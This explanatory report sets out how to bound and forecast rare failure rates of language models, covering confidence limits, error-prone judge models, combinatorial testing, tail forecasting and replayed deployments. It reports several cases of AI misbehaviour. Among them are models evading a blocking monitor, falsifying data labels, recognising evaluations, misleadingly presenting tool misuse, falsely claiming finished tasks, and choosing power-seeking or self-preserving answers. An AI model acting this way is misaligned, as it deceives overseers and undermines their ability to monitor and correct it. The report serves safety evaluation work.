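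Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the texts that models write to try to predict which pairs would fail differently. They compressed the responses of 38 models separately and in pairs, because two texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together. They adjusted the results for which characters the texts contained, then compared them with how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests. On a scale where zero means chance, this agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing by themselves. The compression measure could help a developer choose between candidate models, but even the most different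 pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

Using different models can also help when no vote among them would give the right answer, because disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Knight and Leveson report that Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and switched the lights to red whenever their results differed. Such a system catches every failure, even when both programs fail, unless they give the same wrong result.

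## What a test with few or no failures can show

The calculations so far started from known failure rates, but a developer has only test results, and a test for a rare failure often finds none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues of training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. After this training, OpenAI's o4-mini produced no cases of misgrading, one of the failures under study, in 2,800 outputs. This result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though the rate may still be above zero.

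### The rule of three

As before, n independent outputs with a true failure rate of q contain no failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At a true rate of 0.05%, 2,800 outputs would contain no failure 25% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against that rate. At 0.2%, a clean result would occur only 0.4% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit U is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

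(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so U ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may end before anyone has suffered a rare complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces discussion of it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean test of 2,800 outputs is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.107%, or about 1,070 failures per million outputs.

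Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and 99% confidence takes 4,603. None of the eight public test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is large enough for either. The largest has 2,100 inputs, so a test with no failures would give an upper limit of 0.14% at 95% confidence. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 inputs in AdvBench.

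OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several failure rates of zero. In one test, after a second model blocked one of the agent's actions, Astra never tried to get around the block, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 5% of runs. The card gives the number of runs for another zero. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task 20,000 times, with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra never falsified a data label. The upper limit on the falsification rate in that test is 0.015%, or 150 per million runs.

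A limit on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. When Apollo left out the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

The formula also requires that trials be independent and that nobody change the sample size in response to the results. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same limit for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, warns that shared authorship or related prompts can violate independence. As the earlier calculations of effective sample size showed, n related outputs carry less information than n independent ones. A tester who uses the results to decide when to stop breaks the second condition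 and needs a different method.

### Limits when a test finds a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson limits extend the same reasoning to any number of failures. Let X be the number of failures in n independent outputs. If a test finds x of them, the upper limit U and lower limit L are the solutions of

P(X ≤ x, if the rate is U) = 0.05 and P(X ≥ x, if the rate is L) = 0.05.

The upper limit is the failure rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of producing as few failures as it did, or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of producing as many as it did, or more. Each limit separately holds with 95% confidence, and the range between them holds with 90% confidence.

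| Failures found | Lower limit in 10,000 outputs, per million | Upper limit in 10,000 outputs, per million | Outputs needed for an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 5 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 3 | 82 | 780 | 7,750 |
| 10 | 540 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

A single failure in 10,000 outputs is thus compatible with failure rates that differ almost a hundredfold. With no failures, the lower limit on the rate is zero, however large the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that getting a lower limit above zero for a rare failure takes an enormous number of samples.

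A test that allows zero failures requires the fewest outputs, as the last column shows, but many acceptable models would fail it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule that accepts a rate as below 1% after 299 trials without an event. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, the rule accepts it only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to a model that is only moderately better than the requirement.

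Small tests are also poor at comparing versions of a model. Reichherzer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write one line of code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through how long it takes, then fine-tuned the model to do this securely. Two thousand outputs from each version typically contain no failure, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.15% for both, and the test can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Separating the two rates by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand outputs. In their wider set of 49 model-task combinations, 30 showed no failure in 1,024 outputs, although larger samples had found failures in every one.

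### Limits on a joint rate

The joint rate can't exceed either marginal rate, so an upper limit on either one also applies to the joint rate. Suppose one test of 2,800 outputs finds no wrong deletions, and a separate test of 2,800 finds no false reports. Each marginal rate then has an upper limit of about 1,070 per million, and so does the joint rate. The second test doesn't lower the joint limit, because separate tests don't show how the two faults are related.

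An assumption about how failures depend on each other can greatly lower the limit. The table uses the formula for correlated failures from the section on how often rare properties occur together.

| Assumption about the two faults | Upper limit on the joint rate, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1,070 |
| Correlation of at most 0.1 | 108 |
| Correlation of at most 0.01 | 12 |
| Independence | 1.1 |

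The last three limits have only about 90% confidence because they need both marginal limits to hold. More seriously, they depend almost entirely on the assumed correlation. Neither test contains a case of either fault, so the data can't distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from one of 0.1, and the limit differs ninefold between them.

Recording both properties on the same outputs avoids the assumption. Suppose a test of 10,000 tasks contains 100 wrong deletions and 200 false reports, as in the first table of this report, but no task with both. The marginal counts alone would allow a joint rate of up to about 1.2%. The joint count of zero lowers that limit to 0.03%, about 40 times lower. A developer who publishes only the two marginal rates leaves out the joint count, which takes no extra testing to collect. The joint count fails to lower the limit only when the rarer property never appears,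 because both counts are then zero and give a limit of 3/n.

### How much depends on the prior

A 95% upper confidence limit comes from a method that gives a limit above the true failure rate in at least 95% of tests. This does not mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of a failure rate below its limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test.

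A beta distribution is a convenient prior because updating it takes only addition. If the prior has parameters a and b, then after x failures in n outputs the updated distribution has parameters a + x and b + n − x. A uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 1/2, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. A third prior treats every factor of ten as equally plausible, so a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. The table applies all three to 2,800 outputs without a failure.

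| Prior | Rate that is 95% likely to exceed the true one, per million | Chance of at least one failure in the next million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,070 | 99.7% |
| Jeffreys | 690 | 95% |
| Every factor of ten equally plausible, from one in a billion to one | 165 | 48% |

The uniform prior is less neutral than its near-exact match to the rule of three suggests. It assigns a 99% probability to rates above 1% before the test begins, which is implausible for a catastrophic failure in a modern model. The last prior is more realistic, but its result depends on how low its range extends. Extending the range down to one in a trillion would lower the chance in the last column without any new evidence.

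Claims that a failure is impossible depend even more on the prior. Suppose a developer gives a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero. If the other 50% is spread uniformly over all rates, the clean test raises the probability of zero to 99.96%. If the other 50% is all on a rate of one in 100,000, the same test raises it only to 50.7%, because 2,800 outputs would almost always be clean at that rate too. A Bayesian analysis is useful when there is good evidence for the prior, such as the failure rates of many similar models. Without such evidence, the result is worth publishing under several priors.

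### When the judge makes mistakes

All these limits assume correct labels. In a large test, another model usually labels the outputs, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

Suppose one output in 100,000 is a failure, and the judge flags 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless outputs (its false-alarm rate). A million outputs contain ten failures, and the judge flags nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless outputs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and the share of outputs it flags is about 100 times the failure rate.

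With known error rates, one can correct for this. If the judge has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate a, the flagged share is f = sp + a(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, and so

p = (f − a) / (s − a).

In the example, f is 0.1009% and the formula gives the true failure rate of 0.001%, or ten per million. But at such low rates the formula is practically useless by itself, because a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large error in the result. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.11% and the developer uses 0.1%, the corrected failure rate is about 120 per million. Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error as small as the failure rate would take about ten million harmless outputs with reliable labels.

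Reviewing the flagged outputs works much better. A person who reads all 1,009 finds the nine real failures, and dividing nine by the sensitivity gives an estimated total of ten. This requires reading about 1,000 outputs instead of a million, but the sensitivity still has to be measured. Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs hardly helps, because finding no failures in 3,000 of them would still be consistent with about 1,000 missed failures per million. Developers therefore usually measure sensitivity on failures they have planted or provoked, which may be easier to spot than natural ones.

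The reviewer can also be a second judge model. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Both judges in the table have the error rates above, and an output counts only if both flag it.

| Second judge | Real failures flagged, per million outputs | False flags, per million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 |
| Independent errors | 8 | 1 |
| Repeats 30% of the first judge's false alarms | 8 | 300 |
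| Repeats all the first judge's errors | 9 | 1,000 |

Correlated errors can also make harmless outputs look like combined failures. Suppose a judge checks each output for two faults, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each. About one harmless output in a million will get both labels if the false alarms are independent, but about 1,000 in a million will if the same confusing outputs trigger both. A surprisingly high joint rate may therefore come from the judge's errors rather than the model's behavior, so each apparent combined failure is worth checking separately.

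A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can't be assumed to hold from one set of outputs to another. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared their judge with human labels for 200 outputs and found a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%. These figures imply about 73 correct flags, 17 false ones and 23 missed failures, so nearly half the sample were failures and the false-alarm rate was about 16%. Yet in the full test of one model the judge flagged only 0.63% of outputs, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower. Neither the precision nor the false-alarm rate from the sample would be safe to use for a rare failure.

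Automatic tests that run a program's code make such errors too. Reichherzer and colleagues had a model write programs that read a file without letting it execute hidden commands. They counted five failures in 50,000 outputs from one version of the model and eight in 100,000 from another. All 13 programs failed the security test because they mishandled an error message. The example they print, from the larger sample, used the safe way of reading the file, so its failure doesn't demonstrate the vulnerability. If the other seven in that sample were also safe, the count of dangerous programs there should be zero in 100,000, with an upper limit of 30 per million.

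Missed failures matter most when a judge flags nothing. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n, where n is the number of samples and s is the share of real failures the judge catches. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, and the monitor gave none of them the highest severity rating, which is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The limit is 55 per million tasks if the monitor catches every such action, and 110 if it catches half. Only false alarms and synthetic tests have triggered that rating, so there is no direct evidence of what share of real cases the monitor would catch.

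### Repeating the most promising inputs

New inputs usually improve an estimate of the average failure rate more than repeated outputs from the same inputs do. Repeated outputs help when a developer wants to know which inputs can cause failures, in order to fix them. An input with an elicitation probability of 5% has a 77% chance of producing no failure in five outputs, but only a 0.05% chance of producing none in 150.

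Broadwater and Broadwater tested how to choose which inputs to sample repeatedly. They gave 5,694 safety-test inputs to two small open models, drew five outputs for each, and later drew another 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe outputs hardly changed (7.50% to 7.54%), but the number of inputs with at least one unsafe output rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 inputs with no unsafe outputs among the first five, 790 later produced at least one.

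A simple model trained on the first five outputs then ranked the apparently safe inputs by risk, using the inputs' wording and meaning. In the top tenth of the ranking, 40.8% of inputs later failed, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe ones. Rerunning only that tenth would have taken about 74,000 outputs and found 201 of the hidden failures, while a random tenth would have found about 79. That is 2.54 times as many failures as random choice would find, compared with 1.87 times for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B.

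A much simpler rule, ranking each input by its similarity to the five most similar inputs that had already failed, did nearly as well, with improvements of 2.40 and 1.68 times. Preferring longer inputs helped with Gemma but was worse than random choice with Qwen. For a developer with limited time, testing inputs similar to known failures is probably the best place to start.

Some of the hidden failures may be false alarms. With 150 outputs per input, a false-alarm rate of 0.12% would flag 16% of inputs at least once, the same share the study found for Qwen. False alarms could also explain why the ranking worked if the judge tends to misread certain topics, but not if they were spread evenly. The failure rate in the top tenth is not an estimate of the rate in deployment, because those inputs were the ones ranked most likely to fail.

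### Testing combinations of conditions

A failure may require several conditions at once. For instance, an agent might delete the wrong files unnoticed only if the task is long, a folder contains links and the monitor receives only the agent's summary. Software engineers look for such failures with combinatorial testing, which tests conditions in combination. A combination of conditions can cause a combined failure, in which several faults occur together.

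The basic tool is a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors (or any three, or more) appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. It has 34 valid configurations, but nine tests cover every valid pair of settings. The paper cites analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs would have detected over 70% of faults, and all triples about 90%. Those faults were in ordinary software, and AI models may well be different.

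The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions that are each on or off have 1,024 full combinations, but six tests cover every on/off combination of any two conditions. In the first test, every condition is off. In the other five, each condition is on in three tests, and no two conditions have the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each condition. Any two conditions are on together at least once, because two groups of three can't fit into five tests without overlapping. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because their groups differ.

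Thirteen tests are enough to cover all 960 possible triples of settings. Each test contains 120 triples, so the six pair tests can cover at most 720.

*M3-Test* measured what partial coverage misses. Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about images. They altered the images in 20 ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tested all 400 pairs of image and text changes on every question. One model correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were.

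For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed under all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so the average failure rate over all tests would not show how many questions were vulnerable. Of the questions that also passed the 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 11–14% still failed under another combination. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, and a review confirmed 80–89% of the most fragile failures. Noise and judging errors therefore explain only part of the effect.

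With 25 combined tests per question, covering all the pairs was less effective than two other methods. Pairwise covering arrays found 53–57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. Covering arrays spread tests evenly over the settings, but failures are often concentrated in a few of them.

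Predicting the results of untested combinations can also reduce the number of tests needed. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, trained a statistical model on tests of image and text classifiers with one or two changes, then used it to predict accuracy with three or four. Its error was below 7%, and it took 60–80% less computation. That is useful for classifiers that often fail, but far too coarse for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. They also suggest that three changes are likely to act independently if every pair does, but the earlier example with coins shows why that assumption is unsafe.

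Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts failure. Li and colleagues had claimed that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, disputed this with a model that reads handwritten digits. They rotated the images by 45 degrees and described each by four factors, such as its digit and how dark it was. The model correctly read 49% of the images whose pairs of factor settings had all appeared in its training data, and 18% of the other images. But the overall correlation between coverage and accuracy disappeared when they left out one of the four factors. Coverage is therefore only as informative as the list of factors, which can't include conditions that testers haven't thought of.

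Even complete coverage of a good list doesn't give a failure rate. The tests include both rare and common combinations, so their results don't show how often each will occur in deployment. Cody and colleagues also note that one test per combination may not be enough when a model's outputs vary. If a triple of conditions causes a failure in 10% of outputs and appears in only one test, that test has a 90% chance of missing it. For the ten on-off conditions, 13 tests would cover every triple. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 21%, even if the tests were a random sample of deployment.

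## Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A test with no failures can still show how close its inputs came to causing one. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 among 100 inputs and one in 1,000 among 1,000 inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it is probably higher still. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides a way to estimate how much higher.

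### The maximum of many draws

Suppose a score exceeds x with probability e^(−x). Among n independent draws, the expected number above x is n × e^(−x), which equals one when x is log n (the natural logarithm). The highest score is therefore usually near log n. The chance that it is at most log n + z is

(1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−e^(−z)),

which is called the Gumbel distribution. Its shape does not depend on n, so a larger sample moves the maximum up by a predictable amount without changing how much it varies.

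The maximum grows differently for other scores. The table gives the value that one draw in n exceeds, which is a rough guide to the maximum of n draws.

| Type of limit | Example | 1,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exceeds x with probability e^(−x) | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| Fréchet (heavy tail) | Exceeds x with probability 1/x | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Weibull (upper bound) | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

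If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a distribution that is not a single point, that distribution is one of these three types. MathWorld's *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem* calls this result the extreme-value analogue of the central limit theorem, under which sums of many draws tend towards a normal distribution. According to MathWorld, the same rescaling works for the second-highest score, the third-highest and so on, so several of the top scores can help to estimate the tail.

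Ordinary scores are of little use for forecasting rare failures. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators from extreme value theory use only the k highest of n observations, with k much smaller than n. A forecast from a test of 1,000 inputs may depend on only the ten highest scores.

### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues start by estimating the elicitation probability p of every input in the evaluation. They convert it into a score,

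ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a probability of 1% has −1.5, and a probability of 90% has 2.3. Extrapolating p itself could give a probability above 100%, but every value of ψ converts back into a valid probability.

Next they rank the scores. The highest of m scores stands for the top 1/m of inputs, the second-highest for the top 2/m, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs with a score above ψ, a tail like that of the first example in the table satisfies

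log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Ordinary least squares fits a and b to the ten highest scores. One input in n should then score above −(log n + b)/a, and converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds the same amount to ψ, and so multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the example at the start of this section, p rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so the factor is 3/4. The next three tenfold increases raise p to 10^−2.25, 10^−1.69 and 10^−1.27.

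| Share of inputs | Elicitation probability they exceed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Evaluation |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Evaluation |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, about 2.1% here for 100,000 inputs. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, about one in 800,000 for a threshold of 5%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model produces one output for each of the n inputs. If the whole distribution follows the line, this risk is slightly over 50% for 100,000 inputs, even though no single input is likely to have an elicitation probability much above 2%.

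The choice of a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy with training. A language model's error falls as a power law with the amount of training, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more inputs is also a kind of optimisation. They offer this as intuition, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 inputs for each substance. They repeatedly split these into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 inputs and a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast from the evaluation set with the result in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

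For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal. This baseline extrapolates from typical inputs instead of extreme ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
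|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small, some below 10⁻³⁰, that such an error would hardly matter to a developer. The fitted line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

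The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation inputs to about 1.3 with 1,000. Averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many evaluation sets halved their error, which suggests that much of that error came from chance differences in which ten inputs ranked highest.

In most of these tests, the failure was one exact sentence, so the researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. A combined failure can take countless forms, so its elicitation probability usually has to be estimated by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any output that contained a key term. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when they used the highest probability in the evaluation as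 the forecast. But they drew only 100 to 500 outputs per input, and with so few, an elicitation probability of one in a million is almost always estimated as zero. Fitting the line requires ten inputs with estimates above zero, which would take an enormous number of outputs for a very rare combination. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce that number.

The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant, such as a set for a legal adviser, and measured how likely the model was under each set to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of how often the behaviour would occur were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

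The deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, and each came from the same source as its evaluation set. A real deployment can be millions of times larger than its evaluation, and its users change what they ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports reliable forecasts of worst-query risk, but its test was even easier. It randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to evaluation and 70% to deployment, so the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large and presumably contained other wordings of the requests in the evaluation set.

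### Why the forecast is usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score that actually occurs in deployment:

forecast − actual maximum = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

The rank term is present even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the ten highest scores in an evaluation depend partly on luck. On average, it makes the forecast too high for almost any realistic choice of sizes. This is partly because the method fits log-frequency as a function of score, then uses that line to predict score from log-frequency. The predicted score always rises faster this way than if the method fitted score as a function of log-frequency.

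With a straight tail and ten scores, the average forecast for a deployment ten times as large as the evaluation would match the actual risk at about 22 times as large. The average forecast for a deployment 100 times as large would match the actual risk at about 460 times as large. The forecasts therefore overestimate risk on average, which is the safer error, and the bias is fairly small. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.

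The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. These errors can occur even when the maximum score has a Gumbel limit. For example, the maximum of normally distributed scores approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of S(ψ) still curves downwards at any realistic sample size.

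Both kinds of error occur with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum scored conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, on properties such as toxicity and length. They then used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The forecasts were much too high on average for toxicity and moderately too low for one measure of how improbable the text was. They attribute the largest overestimates to scores with an upper limit, because the forecast line continues past that limit.

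The occupancy term is the dangerous one. It applies when a rare group of inputs with very high scores is absent from the evaluation but present in deployment. If the group makes up a fraction ε of inputs, and the evaluation has m inputs and the deployment N, the probability of this is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ] ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)).

The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary inputs and contain no information about the group. The forecast is too low by roughly the gap between the group's highest score and the highest score among ordinary inputs.

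### A combined failure as a missing group

The coding agent with the hidden condition shows how a combined failure can create such a group. One task in 10,000 has the condition. In those tasks, each of three faults has a 50% chance of occurring, so all three occur together 12.5% of the time. Suppose ordinary tasks now vary a little, so that the elicitation probability for all three faults exceeds 10⁻⁸ in one ordinary task in 100 and 10⁻⁷ in one in 1,000.

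An evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none with the condition, but a deployment of 100,000 tasks will contain about ten. Extrapolating a line fitted to the ordinary tasks multiplies the exponent by 7/8 for each tenfold increase in the number of tasks, which gives a worst-query risk of about four in a million. The true risk is 12.5%, nearly 30,000 times as high. The usual upward bias would raise the forecast only to about 12 in a million.

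The forecast is just as misleading about aggregate risk. It puts the chance of at least one combined failure in the 100,000 tasks at about 0.01%, but the tasks with the hidden condition raise the actual chance to about 71%.

Combining faults makes the gap much wider. If the three faults are equally likely and independent within each task, the forecast for any one of them is the cube root of the forecast for all three, or about 1.6%. The true maximum for one fault is 50%, so the forecast is about 30 times too low. For all three together, it is too low by a factor of 30 × 30 × 30, or nearly 30,000. A developer who checked the method only on single faults could therefore find its errors tolerable and still badly underestimate how often all three occur together.

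A slightly larger evaluation doesn't solve the problem. An evaluation needs about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including even one with the condition. At that size, the number of such tasks among the ten highest scores and the slope of the line both vary between evaluations. The forecast becomes dependable only when nearly all of the ten highest scores come from tasks with the condition, which requires well over 100,000 tasks. Deliberately including tasks with suspected common causes of failure, such as very long tasks, would require far fewer, but their share of deployment would have to be estimated from other data.

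### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum also propose changing the model so that the forecast works better. Their training objective, the forecastability loss, is

L = Σⱼ wⱼ × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)².

At each training step, they randomly split a pool of inputs into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the evaluation set and compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set. The weights wⱼ give every order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. Training then adjusts the model to reduce L.

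A model can become more predictable by failing more often, such as by leaking a secret in response to every input. To prevent this, the researchers blocked any part of the training signal that would raise the risk of failure on an input. Another penalty kept the model's general behaviour or performance from deteriorating.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, had a one-word password and instructions never to reveal it. The risk of a prompt was the probability that the model's next token would be the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were far riskier than the rest, so they were usually absent from the 44 evaluation prompts but present among the 891 deployment prompts. The training cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold on passwords not seen in training. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the worst leaks just as much, but it cut the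 forecast error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour on unrelated conversations over 100 times as much.

The improvement was much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4 over three runs, partly because the original forecasts were already better.

The second experiment used a program that had to cross an eight-by-eight grid without stepping on traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The risk was measured as the program's regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. Forecastability training cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for training directly to reduce regret. With a simple correction to the forecasts afterwards, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively. Worst-case regret fell to less than a third of its original level.

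These experiments are too small to show that the approach would work on a commercial model. Both also included examples of the rare group in the training pool. A developer who doesn't know that very long tasks cause combined failures, and has no such tasks in the training pool, could not use this method to close the gap.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids assumptions about the tail by testing a new model on a very large sample of realistic inputs. It replaces the last response in real conversations with one from the new model. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and had another model check the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The share of simulated responses in a category is the forecast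 of that category's rate after release.

When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 also classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with about 99% or more of the conversations in conventional evaluations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to distort these forecasts.

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. When a category's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right in seven (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in either model and so could not predict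 any change. Over all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of these, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but before looking at the results.

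The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which combines misuse of a search tool with a misleading presentation. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

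Agents that edit files are harder to simulate, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the results of the agent's commands, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then tested whether a third model could tell the simulated ending of a session from the real one. When the simulator had only basic information, the third model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code, and records of past commands, the error rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the endings were indistinguishable.

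The method can measure rates as low as one in 200,000 messages, but only for failures the developer already knows to look for. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their search for new kinds of misbehaviour would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. For the researchers to be confident of getting ten cases, a new kind of failure must have a rate of about one in 35,000.

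The coding agent's three-fault failure, at 12.5 per million tasks, lies between these two limits. A sample of 700,000 tasks would contain about nine cases. That is enough for a rough estimate if the developer was already counting that combination. If nobody had thought to count it, the developer would need ten cases, and the chance of getting at least that many would be only 38%.

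## Estimating a rare failure from models that fail more often

A failure that is too rare to count in one model may be common in another. For example, a version from before safety training might fail in one output out of 10, and the finished model in one out of 100,000. In 2026, several research groups published methods that use such a model to estimate the finished model's failure rate.

### Importance sampling

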